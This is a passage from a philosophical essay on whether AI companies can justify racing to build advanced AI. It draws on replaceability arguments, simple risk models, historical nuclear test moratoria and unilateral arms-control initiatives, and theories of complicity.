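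Parfit's later view still demands a lot of builders, who are rarely certain what their rivals will do. But it applies only where refraining can't make things worse, and a builder who expects a careless rival to win will say that refraining can. That builder is in the position of Regan's Whiff and Poof, who each do harm by changing course alone. The builder needs good evidence about what the others will do, and a slight chance that they will stop is not enough to make stopping right.

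### Imperfect replacements

The philosopher William MacAskill turned the no-difference argument into career advice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014), a charity worker saves ten lives a week, but her replacement would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one more life a week. He applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose she works for a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. If another engineer would have taken the job and caused the same emissions, nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people who receive her donations are better off.

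The argument works only if she does no more harm than her replacement would have. If she does more, MacAskill requires that the harm be an unintended side effect of a much greater good. He also refuses to extend the argument to hired killers and concentration camp guards, even though others would fill those jobs too. Oskar Schindler is one of his examples of someone who passes the test. Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

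A leading AI company hires the best researchers it can find and tells investors that its models are better than anyone else's. If that is true, the company probably moves the field faster than a replacement would, so it can't pass MacAskill's test by claiming to do no more harm than the replacement. It has to claim that it does a much greater good, which means giving up the argument that its work makes no difference.

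80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill helped to found, later said it had overstated the importance of replaceability. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), it warned that people need a much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that replaceability makes their impact small, and that someone who suits a job well is probably not especially replaceable. "Someone else would do it" is therefore least true of the researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire.

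One researcher's departure can make a small difference even if someone else takes the job. Suppose a laboratory takes three months to replace a researcher, and the replacement is 90% as productive. In the first year, the laboratory loses three months of work during the search and another 0.9 months afterwards, for a total of 3.9 months. If it employs a thousand researchers, that is about 0.03% of the year's research. The worldwide loss may be smaller if the researcher joins a rival, or larger if others also leave.

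The no-difference argument is much more plausible for most employees than for the people who start or lead a company. When someone declines a job, the number of jobs usually stays the same, but founding a company adds a competitor. Some of the new company's staff and money would have gone to its rivals anyway, but the rest is new to the field, and every existing company has one more reason to hurry.

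The argument is also somewhat circular when everyone uses it. Suppose each of three companies truthfully says that the other two will continue even if it stops. Each statement is true only because the other two accept the same excuse. Glover describes similar *spirals*, in which the number of people who do something affects how many others will do it. In a run on a currency, each seller has a good reason to sell because everyone else is selling.

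Glover doubts that it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?", because a full description of the act has to include the fact that others will do it anyway. But as Parfit shows in his draft, I have to take your choice as given only when I ask what *I* should do, not when we ask what *we* should do. Three companies that could meet and agree to stop therefore can't treat one another's racing as given.

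States can create the same kind of circle. *Against racing to AGI* describes how the belief that a rival will inevitably race may be self-fulfilling, since a state that acts on it may convince the rival that it has to race to avoid domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its opponent were certain to race, because they think no real opponent is. The circularity objection would not apply to such an opponent, because it would race whether or not anyone else did.

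### The Race to the Top

Amodei says that Anthropic makes AI safer, not that it makes no difference. His Race to the Top relies on competitive pressure to copy responsible practices. In his November 2026 essay, he denies that it is a race to finish safe AI before anyone else finishes unsafe AI.

Some of that pressure comes from recruits who choose the more careful company, and Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that its rivals can use and detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Anthropic doesn't have to win for any of this to work, but its rivals do have to notice what it does and find it worthwhile to copy.

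Rivals copy whatever works, whether it is a safety practice that attracts recruits or a more capable model that attracts customers. Competition favours safety over speed only if safety wins more business, and most customers can recognise a better model more easily than a better safety test. Amodei accepts part of this and admits that leading also accelerates the field. He calls this "a real tension" and says that Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage it, has made many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or much of its lead.

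In his view, Anthropic's record validates the strategy. The record could show that rivals adopted a practice after Anthropic did, which would be real evidence that Anthropic raised their standards. But the strategy's success also depends on how fast those rivals would have moved if Anthropic had never existed, which is much harder to learn from the record.

### When entering the race pays

A simple example shows how the two effects compete. Suppose that if a careful developer stays out, a careless one is sure to win, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the careful developer enters, it has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the risk if it wins is 10%. Entry then lowers the total risk by 3.3 percentage points, to (2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 10%), or 16.7%.

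But two competing developers move faster than one alone. If the extra speed adds the same amount of risk whoever wins, the careful developer's entry reduces the overall risk only if that amount is less than 3.3 points. If each lost month of safety work adds one point, entry still reduces the risk if it brings the technology forward by three months, but not if it does so by four.

In general, the limit is the entrant's chance of winning multiplied by the difference between the two developers' risks. Small changes to the assumptions move it a good deal:

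| Assumption | Entry pays if added speed raises risk by less than |
|---|---|
| The example as stated | 3.3 points |
| The entrant's chance of winning is one in ten | 1.0 point |
| The entrant's own risk is 17%, not 10% | 1.0 point |
| Another careful developer already had a one-in-four chance | 2.5 points |
| The careless developer copies some safety practices, and its risk falls to 17% | 5.3 points |

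The fourth row assumes that the entrant reduces both existing developers' chances of winning proportionally. A careful company does less good if it partly displaces another careful company, which matters because several leading companies in the field say they are careful.

The last row represents the Race to the Top. Amodei objects to treating the probability of an AI disaster as fixed, because developers can change the risk by how they build. If he is right that safe practices spread, a careful company can speed up AI development much more before it does net harm.

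A company can have some of this influence without leading, so following may still reduce risk more. Suppose that leading has the effects in the last row but also adds 4 points of risk by speeding up development, so that total risk falls by only 1.3 points. Suppose also that a company that follows has a one-in-ten chance of winning, persuades the careless developer to cut its risk from 20% to 18%, and adds only 1 point by speeding up development. Total risk then falls by 1.8 points. These numbers are invented, and other numbers could favour leading.

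Nobody can measure most of these quantities. Forecasters can roughly guess a company's chance of winning from its computing power, revenue and model test results. The risk of disaster is far harder to estimate because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Outsiders can see that one company tests its models more thoroughly than another, but they can't calculate how much that difference changes the risk.

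The effect of added speed is even harder to measure, because it depends on how fast the field would have moved without the company. Researchers could look at whether rivals moved up their own model releases after a competitor's launch, though rivals might have been planning to do that already. Researchers can more easily document which safety practices rivals have copied.

The calculation shows what a builder has to believe to justify entering, but it can't show whether entering was right, because the uncertainty about these numbers is much larger than 3.3 points. A company that says "better us than them" could publish its estimates of its rivals' risk, its own risk and the speed it adds, so that other people can criticise them.

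### Who judges which developer is careful

At present the builder usually makes these estimates itself, and it stands to gain money and influence if they favour building. Even an honest builder can get them wrong. Several founders can each believe their company is the most careful, but at most one of them is right. In the table, a founder who thinks the company's risk is 10% when it is really 17% overestimates the room for added speed by more than a factor of three.

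Even people with no bias can start too many companies. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. When any one of several people can take a step alone, the person most likely to take it is the one who most overestimates its value. Suppose that five groups are each considering whether to start an AI company, and that a new company would raise the risk of disaster by 2 points. Each group makes an unbiased, independent estimate, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. Any one group then has about a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that its company would lower the risk. The chance that at least one of the five does so is about 84%, and with ten groups it is over 97%.

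Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this situation lean towards what the group would decide. If a founder knows that four equally informed and well-meaning groups considered the same step and declined, the founder should take this as evidence against it, even if the founder's own reasoning still seems sound.

The unilateralist's curse is most serious when one person can do all the damage alone, as when a scientist publishes the recipe for a dangerous virus. A fifth AI company somewhat speeds up the development of advanced AI but doesn't determine whether it happens, so one mistaken entry does less harm, although several can add up. The founders' errors are also probably correlated, because many of them have worked together and read the same arguments. This makes it less likely that any of them enters by mistake, but more likely that several do if one does.

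### Keeping the ability to stop

Joining a race may also make a careful developer less careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a simple model by Carlsmith. At any time, a developer can safely handle a certain level of capability, which rises as safety research progresses. Tests help it judge how close its models are to that level. If they are about to exceed it, the developer needs to be able to hold back, an ability the paper calls *capability restraint*.

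Competition makes it harder for a developer to stop, and safety research then loses much of its value. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if the developer can't stop. This is a problem for the Race to the Top, in which a careful company hopes its rivals will copy practices such as testing, because rivals could copy every test and still release the models that fail.

Racing also leaves less time for research. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers who would have had a year to study a model before its successor arrived have only six months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge the counterargument that researchers need powerful models to study and can use them to do some of the work. Faster progress gives researchers those models sooner but leaves less time with each one.

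Their paper is about states, and the evidence on companies is mixed. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, and OpenAI paused parts of its development that summer, so a leading company can hold back briefly despite competition. A safety problem that took two years to solve would be a much harder test, because a company that waited for the solution might no longer be among the leaders.

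### If a worse rival would lead

Builders reply that somebody will lead, and that it should not be an authoritarian state or a reckless company. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Fear of a worse leader also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and later Anthropic, and each gave the existing companies another competitor.

One way to test the reply is to ask who would lead if the builder stopped. If Anthropic had stopped in late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have led, not a Chinese company. Fear of China therefore supports Anthropic's work only to the extent that Anthropic lengthens the American lead, for instance by making its American rivals work faster. Amodei counts that acceleration as a downside. To show that a reckless rival would lead, Anthropic would have to argue that OpenAI or Google is reckless, and few chief executives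 want to say that about companies whose cooperation they need.

It is also uncertain how hard China is trying to build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". This weakens the "better us than them" argument, but a country that isn't racing can still take the lead if everyone ahead of it stops for long enough. Even then, the argument gives no reason to widen a lead that is already sufficient.

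A developer may not keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies can't yet prevent a determined state from stealing their models. They put the companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to withstand the top-priority operations of the best-resourced states. A rival can also train its own system on the answers of a better one. The careful developer may therefore be helping the authoritarian state develop its AI. Better security would help prevent this, and so might the export controls that Amodei supports. A company that cites the authoritarian threat as its reason for building has a particularly strong duty to make its models hard to steal.

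How much it matters who leads also depends on the kind of disaster. If the main danger is that the winner will use AI to dominate everyone else, a democratic developer may be far safer than an authoritarian one, and a careful entrant can justify speeding up the race a fair amount. Good intentions help much less if the main danger is that nobody will be able to control the technology. Suppose that the risk is 20% when the careless developer wins and 19% when the careful one does. With the same one-in-three chance of winning, entry reduces the overall risk only if the added speed contributes less than a third of a percentage point. "Better us than them" therefore justifies the least added speed for builders who call for a stop because AI may escape human control.

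## What stopping alone achieves

A builder who cannot rely on "better us than them" can still use premise 3, that stopping alone would change little or make things worse. No leading AI company has stopped for good, so nobody has seen what would follow. But one economist has modelled it, and governments have several times given up weapons or weapons tests before their rivals did.

### One laboratory out of three

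*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical laboratories during a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period takes 18 months, and each laboratory puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research, and the rest into serving customers.

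Running a powerful system adds some risk every month, and training a stronger one adds more, because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers both risks. A laboratory that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. A disaster at any of the three laboratories ruins them all. If there is no disaster, one of them wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5.

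Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% chance of disaster at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group. Gan sets the pull of the prize so that the laboratories choose to race at 50%. The results are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting disaster.

In this scenario a laboratory has strong reasons to race. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.0025. A laboratory choosing for itself would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. About 94% of the difference comes from the prize it might lose, and the rest arises because it counts only a third of the danger it creates.

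Gan next holds one laboratory to a lower research share and works out how the other two respond:

| Research share of the laboratory that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three keep to its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The three laboratories would jointly do best at a share of 0.06%. That pace is close to a halt, and if they all kept to it, the period would lengthen to 69 months.

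Both sides can cite the last row. One laboratory that nearly halts lowers the risk of disaster by 18 percentage points. That is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve, and disaster remains more likely than not. But it is almost as large a reduction as if all three laboratories kept racing and spent five times as much of their computing power on safety, which would lower the risk to about 54%.

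Most of the 18 points do not depend on how the rivals react. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to about 61% even if both rivals carried on at 50%, because the third laboratory would add almost nothing to the danger. The other four points come from the rivals slowing down. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each rival has about an even chance of the prize, so it gains less from extra speed and would lose more in a disaster. A slight cut by one laboratory would not make the rivals slow down. If the prize were smaller compared with what the companies are worth anyway, they would respond to a slight cut by speeding up.

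Under the same formulas, slowing down cuts the laboratory's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about one in eighty. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, while each rival's roughly doubles. Its owners would rather race, but these calculations count only the companies' own money. People outside the companies have no prize to lose and would be safer. So a builder in this scenario could truthfully say that stopping alone would hurt the company, but could not truthfully say that it would change little.

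The 18-point reduction would be smaller if the starting risk were lower. Gan treats 25% as a cautious lower case. From there, the risk would fall to about 18.5% if one developer nearly halted and its rivals kept their pace.

The safer a company is, the less it reduces the risk by stopping alone. The model leaves this out because it treats the laboratories as identical. If the company that slows had caused only a tenth of the danger, the risk would fall from 75% to about 71%, again assuming its rivals kept their pace.

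Some of Gan's other simplifications make unilateral restraint look better than it is. When a real company stops, some of its researchers, customers and chips go to its rivals, who can then speed up, but in Gan's model every laboratory keeps its own. The model also has no foreign rivals, and the danger is the same whichever laboratory wins. Other simplifications make restraint look worse. Each laboratory knows what the others want and picks one pace that it never changes, so stopping cannot reassure a rival, embarrass it or move a legislature to act.

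### Governments that moved first

Governments have often used restraint to change a rival's mind. In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) call such moves *unilateral initiatives*, in which one state or a group of states reduces or eliminates weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. But governments tend to give up weapons they can spare, so the historical cases may make restraint look easier than it is.

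**The test moratorium, 1958–1961.** In March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting tests and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. This put great political pressure on Washington (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). President Eisenhower had liked the idea of a moratorium since 1954, partly for the sake of appearances. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers. In August 1958 he offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three hurried through some last tests, and the United States stopped on 31 October.

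The Soviet Union kept testing for a few more days. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) declared that this freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off on testing "for the time being" anyway. Strict reciprocity would have ended the moratorium in its first week, but because Eisenhower waited, it lasted almost three years.

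No inspectors policed it. Experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But the governments could not agree on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. Khrushchev later explained that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A rival that is behind may refuse inspection to hide its weakness, even if it is keeping its word.

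Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his military and during a crisis over Berlin. The Soviet Union carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. The two countries held more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as they and Britain had held in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, so to some extent the moratorium only postponed the tests.

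On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". His next sentence, also quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, was "We will not be the first to resume." Like a conditional pledge, this promise depended on what rivals did, but Kennedy stopped first and would hold back until another state tested.

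Kennedy gave up little by halting atmospheric tests. The United States had just finished a large series of tests, could continue underground, and could easily detect Soviet explosions in the atmosphere from abroad. The Soviet Union also refrained from atmospheric testing, and eight weeks later it signed a treaty with the United States and Britain that banned all but underground tests. The halt probably helped two governments reach an agreement that both already wanted. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been corresponding in secret, Kennedy announced new talks in the same speech as the halt, and the United States had proposed a similar ban three times since 1959. Burr and Montford note that the treaty also made underground testing routine. France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere for years.

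In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without requiring other countries to do the same. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attack, and its generals saw little use for weapons that act slowly and can drift back over their own troops. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but it provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a larger programme than the one Nixon had closed. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

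The Soviet Union plainly took advantage of American restraint, but it is hard to show that the restraint made anyone worse off. The Soviets had worked on biological weapons for decades before 1969, and the United States kept its nuclear deterrent. But Nixon's example did not persuade the people it most needed to persuade. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme and later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying.

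**Gorbachev's test halt, 1985–1987.** Mikhail Gorbachev gave up more by stopping all Soviet nuclear tests, including underground ones, from 6 August 1985. He offered to continue the halt for as long as the United States also refrained from testing, but it did not. In December he offered to admit American inspectors to the Soviet Union if the United States joined the halt. Time reported that the hint of inspections led President Reagan to reconsider his flat refusal to discuss a test ban. Reagan proposed talks between experts, but American tests continued.

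Gorbachev extended the halt in nuclear testing several times. When he extended it in August 1986, he challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at their next summit (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). American officials suspected a publicity campaign. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the US government's service for monitoring foreign broadcasts, thought he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

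They were partly right. In a secret memorandum that December, published as the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), senior Soviet officials wrote that the halt had great political importance. They also counted 23 American tests during it and warned that waiting longer might harm Soviet security. They recommended resuming only after the first American test of 1987, and offering to stop again whenever the United States did. Both countries tested in February 1987. Gorbachev's halt had lasted about 18 months and had not stopped any American programme. Bidgood and Revill point out that rivals sometimes respond to such gestures late or indirectly, but the United States did not stop testing until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

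On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, and take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Together the cuts covered thousands of weapons, with no treaty or inspections, and outsiders have never been able to confirm how fully Russia kept Gorbachev's promise. Both leaders acted in large part because the Cold War was ending and an attempted coup in Moscow that August had made them worry about who controlled the Soviet weapons.

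Rivals matched the restraint in 1963 and 1991, when both sides already wanted much the same thing. In 1985 Reagan's government wanted to keep testing, and a Soviet halt gave it no reason to stop. These cases roughly fit the game tables. Moving first can bring about cooperation in an assurance game, but it does not change what a rival prefers in a prisoner's dilemma. A government often cannot tell which game it is in until it has moved.

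Each of these governments also kept a nuclear arsenal, so a rival that cheated could gain an advantage but not conquer it. An AI company that stopped training new models would have less protection from its rivals, though it would not face conquest.

### An arms race in reverse

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a middle course between racing and stopping, which he called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT.

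Osgood had explained the idea to Tocsin, a disarmament group at Harvard, weeks after the test moratorium collapsed. According to the Harvard Crimson's report, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he thought the arms race itself was a reason for hope. Each side matched the other's military moves, which showed that they were paying attention to each other and might match peaceful moves as readily. He suggested that the United States withdraw from some foreign bases, or let its early-warning system serve both sides, to show that it did not plan to strike first.

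Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes the rules for GRIT from Osgood's book. The state announces each step before taking it, explains that the step is part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the rival to reciprocate in some form. The steps vary, and may be scientific or economic as well as military, so that the rival cannot predict the next one. The state takes bigger risks only as the rival responds. But it continues for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at first, and this is the biggest difference between GRIT and a promise to stop when others do.

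Small steps help with the problem of trust. A developer that would need to be almost certain of its rival before stopping completely can take a small step on much weaker evidence, see what the rival does, and revise its estimate before risking more. So premise 3 may be false of a small step taken in public, even if it is true of a complete stop.

The events of 1963 looked like a test of the theory. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after Kennedy's speech, and the two governments soon agreed on a hotline. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that they also made matching cuts in defence budgets, bomb material production and troops in Central Europe.

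Bunn also writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but the evidence for that is thin. Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, notes that Kennedy's papers list the book, including a copy sent by someone in Michigan, but this doesn't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. If Bundy was right, nobody was following Osgood's plan in 1963, though the events of that year still show that one concession can lead to another.

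The exchange slowed that autumn, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought this was because it had worked too well. Moscow began to offer its own concessions, which Washington had to match or lose the goodwill that had built up, while West Germany objected and an election approached. A government that starts such a process may not control where it goes.

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations whom Bidgood cites, raised a more serious problem, which is that the stakes and the temptation to cheat grow with each round. A rival that has matched five small steps has shown that it can be trusted with small steps, and may have matched them in order to profit from the sixth. Osgood seems to have taken this problem seriously, because in 1980 he expanded his rules and put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral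 Initiatives*, doubted that officials under stress would respond as reasonably as the theory required. He also expected resistance from factory workers whose jobs depended on making weapons.

Writers also disagree about what makes a good first step. Bunn describes Osgood's steps as small and reversible, so that the state loses little if nobody responds. Bidgood and Revill advise governments that want a response to choose steps that require a substantial sacrifice and are hard to reverse. A rival can dismiss a step that sacrifices nothing, but a state may be unable to make a large sacrifice. Bidgood and Revill also recommend telling the rival privately beforehand, so that it is less likely to dismiss the announcement as propaganda.

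### Disarming whatever the other side does

In the 1980s, philosophers and churches argued about whether the United States and its allies should give up nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Giving them up would have been a far larger step.

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that the Western powers had to give up nuclear deterrence at once, whatever the consequences. They accepted that Soviet domination might be one of them. They reasoned that it is always wrong to kill innocent people intentionally, and therefore wrong to intend to kill them even on a condition, such as "if you attack us first". In their view, nuclear deterrence involves that intention because it threatens whole cities.

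Deterrence is hard to defend as a bluff, because thousands of people have to stand ready to carry out the threat, and they cannot all know that nobody means it. Gregory Kavka had made a better defense in 1978. He argued that it may be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, if forming the intention makes it much less likely that anyone will have to act on it. The dispute is over whether an intention should be judged morally by the act intended or by its own effects. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also denied that anyone could settle the matter by weighing consequences, because lives and political freedom cannot be measured on a common scale.

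Douglas Lackey did weigh the consequences, and he also favored disarmament. In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), he compared American nuclear superiority, rough equality with the Soviet Union, and unilateral nuclear disarmament. An attack on a disarmed United States might be more likely than an all-out war between two armed powers, but it would kill far fewer people. In an example with invented numbers, deterrence carries a 2% chance of a war that kills 200 million people, or four million expected deaths, while disarmament carries a 10% chance of an attack that kills 20 million, or two million expected deaths.

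The result reverses if the chance of an attack on the disarmed country exceeds 20%, and nobody can confidently rule that out. In *Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament* (1983), Kavka questioned whether Lackey's estimates could support his conclusion. A disarmed country might also have to give in to threats, or might rearm in a crisis, when an enemy would have the most reason to strike before it finished. Russell Hardin's reply, *Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament* (1983), discussed mutual disarmament, an option missing from Lackey's three. If unilateral disarmament makes mutual disarmament less likely, because a state that has scrapped its weapons has none left to trade, comparing it with deterrence alone is misleading. But if a state keeps its weapons as bargaining chips and never bargains with them, mutual disarmament isn't really one of its options, and Lackey's comparison is the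 right one.

The US Catholic bishops took a position close to the conditional defence. Their pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) followed Pope John Paul II, who had said the year before that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament, but not as an end in itself. The bishops called their acceptance of deterrence "strictly conditioned". A state could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs. It should seek enough weapons for that purpose rather than superiority, and should judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops did not ask the United States to disarm alone, but they urged it to take limited first steps for a fixed period, after which it would no longer be bound by them if the Soviet Union had not responded. This is close to Osgood's proposal.

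In November 2017, Pope Francis condemned the very possession of nuclear weapons, and in Hiroshima two years later he called it immoral. One can read this as a change of principle, since he stressed the weapons' humanitarian effects and the danger of accidents, both of which had existed all along. It could also mean that the 1983 condition had failed, because states still treated deterrence as permanent rather than as a step towards disarmament.

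That finding is open to dispute. By 2017 the world's nuclear stockpile was roughly three quarters smaller than when the bishops wrote, although the nuclear powers were modernising what remained. The bishops had set no deadline and no measure of progress, so a government could still say that it was moving towards disarmament and needed more time. A builder that calls its work a stage on the way to a general stop can say the same indefinitely, unless it states in advance what would count as failure.

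## Is taking part wrong in itself?

John Finnis and his co-authors would have rejected nuclear deterrence even if it had been the surest way to achieve disarmament, because of what it required people to intend. The same kind of objection can apply to builders. Even if a developer has judged its rivals correctly, works more carefully than they do, and causes no net harm, taking part could be wrong in itself, and premise 5 of the conditional defence would then be false.

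### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known example comes from Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever has the best consequences overall. Williams imagines George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the post will go to someone who is likely to push the research harder.

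A utilitarian would think it obvious that George should take the job, since his family gains and the research goes more slowly. Williams objects that this ignores the special responsibility people have for what they do, as opposed to what others do. He connects this responsibility with integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions he lives by, and the utilitarian expects him to set it aside because of what another chemist would do.

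Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is wrong for George. In a companion case, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, and objects only to treating this as obvious. He doesn't deny that consequences matter, and he gives no rule for when a person should refuse.

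Glover tried to justify refusals like George's by their side effects, but Williams distrusts this kind of argument. George might feel terrible in the job, but if taking it was right, a utilitarian has to call his guilt irrational and give it little weight. His refusal would not set much of an example either, since hardly anyone would hear of it. More people would hear if the head of an AI company refused, but refusing for that reason is still acting on consequences.

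A leading AI company resembles the keen rival more than it resembles George, because it competes to train the best models. But Amodei believes people can build AI safely and has spent years trying to, so Williams's argument about integrity gives him no reason to stop. The argument is a bigger problem for a builder who thinks nobody should be building AI at all.

### Joining in, contributing, and degrees of blame

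Even someone who thinks George should refuse may find it hard to say what he would do wrong by accepting. One answer is complicity, which means being to blame for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit.

Christopher Kutz argued in a 2000 book that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. If I buy the wine for a picnic and you buy the cheese, each of us acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say "we did it". On his view, the same is true of each person who takes part when a group does wrong.

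*Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) discusses two of Kutz's cases. In the first, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz thinks he is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. In the second, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, works in a university laboratory on technology that the military funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

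If Kutz is right, replaceability doesn't excuse an AI company's staff. An engineer who says "I only keep the computers running" is in Miriam's position, and is accountable even if a dozen applicants could do the job equally well. But Kutz's account requires a shared project, which colleagues have. Rival companies are trying to beat each other, so it is much less clear that Anthropic is accountable for what OpenAI does. Katz, who writes about the complicity of consumers, similarly doubts that buying a company's products counts as joining a group action.

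Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology, because some people have no trouble keeping their job and its purpose separate in their minds. She asks instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the organisation's rules and aims. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS, who could not coherently see himself as an upright judge while his office rested on the principles of the SS. By her test, a safety researcher can coherently claim to protect the public only if the employer's rules let safety findings change what it does. If no finding could ever delay a release, the claim is false even if the researcher sincerely believes it.

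Gardner (2006) argues in *Complicity and causality* that complicity requires a causal contribution. On his view, a contribution can be causal even if the outcome doesn't depend on it. Someone who lends tools to a burglar has contributed to that burglary, even if the burglar would have got in some other way.

Gardner applies this to an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't do it, somebody else will. The dealer may be right that the same number of arms would be sold without him. But Gardner argues that the dealer can't offset his own deals against the rival deals he prevents, because he is answerable for his own deals in a way that he isn't for other people's. He can cite his rivals' deals to justify his own only if he deals in order to prevent theirs, and arms dealers who use this defence clearly don't.

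Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that a person can be complicit without contributing anything, for example by giving a burglar a spare set of tools that the burglar never uses. Kutz writes mainly about the US government lawyers whose memoranda cleared the way for abusive interrogations after the attacks of September 2001. Much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda, and some of it may have happened before they were written. He requires only that an accomplice's act be of a kind that might have made a difference.

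The two accounts differ on a researcher who develops a faster training method that the company tests and then discards. Kutz would call the researcher complicit in what the company goes on to build. Gardner would call the work a failed attempt to contribute, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. If the method goes into the finished model, they agree that the researcher still needs a justification, even if someone else would have done the same work.

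Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, began thinking about complicity after a medical talk in a war-torn country. A young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape, and she said yes. According to the review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, the book she wrote with Goodin, a philosopher, treats complicity as a matter of degree and sometimes the best choice in a bad situation.

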